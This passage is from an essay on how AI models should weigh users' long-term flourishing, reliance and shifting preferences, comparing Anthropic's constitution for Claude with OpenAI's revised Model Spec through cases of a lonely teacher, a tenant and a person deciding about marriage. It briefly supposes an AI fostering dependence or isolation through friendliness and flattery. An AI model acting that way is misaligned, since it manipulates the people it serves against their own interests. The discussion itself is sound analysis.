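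Honesty is not enough to protect the teacher. An AI that is friendly, interesting and available at any hour might make him content with less without saying anything false. A standard of conduct would also have to cover how much an AI encourages people to depend on it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies use a mixture of these policies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and plays a central part in training them, is the more specific about long-term interests. It asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally, and the goals behind them. If a user asks Claude to change some code in a way it thinks is a mistake, Claude can say so but should respect the user's decision. Claude should also give weight to the user's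 long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

Anthropic considers a person's reliance on Claude acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just give it to them. It would be different if they had said they wanted to improve their programming.

Askell and colleagues give Claude fairly clear guidance about the teacher. They say that Claude can support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support. They also count flattery and encouraging isolation among the things people generally recognise as harmful. With the tenant, Claude could explain that her satisfaction may not last and then help her look for a flat.

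Endorsement on reflection doesn't specify when the person reflects. The teacher would reject heavy reliance on Claude if he thought about it now, but might endorse it after a year of happily chatting with it. The single person might endorse Claude's help with the wedding beforehand and wish afterwards that they had stayed single, having thought equally carefully both times. Respecting their autonomy means leaving the decision to them, but that doesn't settle what Claude should say if they ask which life would be better for them.

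OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, as well as their specific instructions, to use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. The company organises the new version around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

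According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes faithfulness as understanding people and helping them pursue what matters to them. It describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. These values would give a model reason to help the teacher meet people and to let the single person decide about marriage.

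The revision also adds guidance on how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants. People often misremember how they used to feel, as the kidney patients did, but a model with records of the tenant's last two moves could show her that each flat had pleased her for about two years. Memories are harder to use when a want has reversed. The single person's old messages are good evidence only of what they wanted before the wedding. A model that tries to be faithful to their intent still has to decide whether the earlier or the current intention should count.

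Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the new Model Spec is similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. His main criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about someone who married with a model's encouragement and now wants its help to leave would be a better test of how the model should treat old and new preferences.
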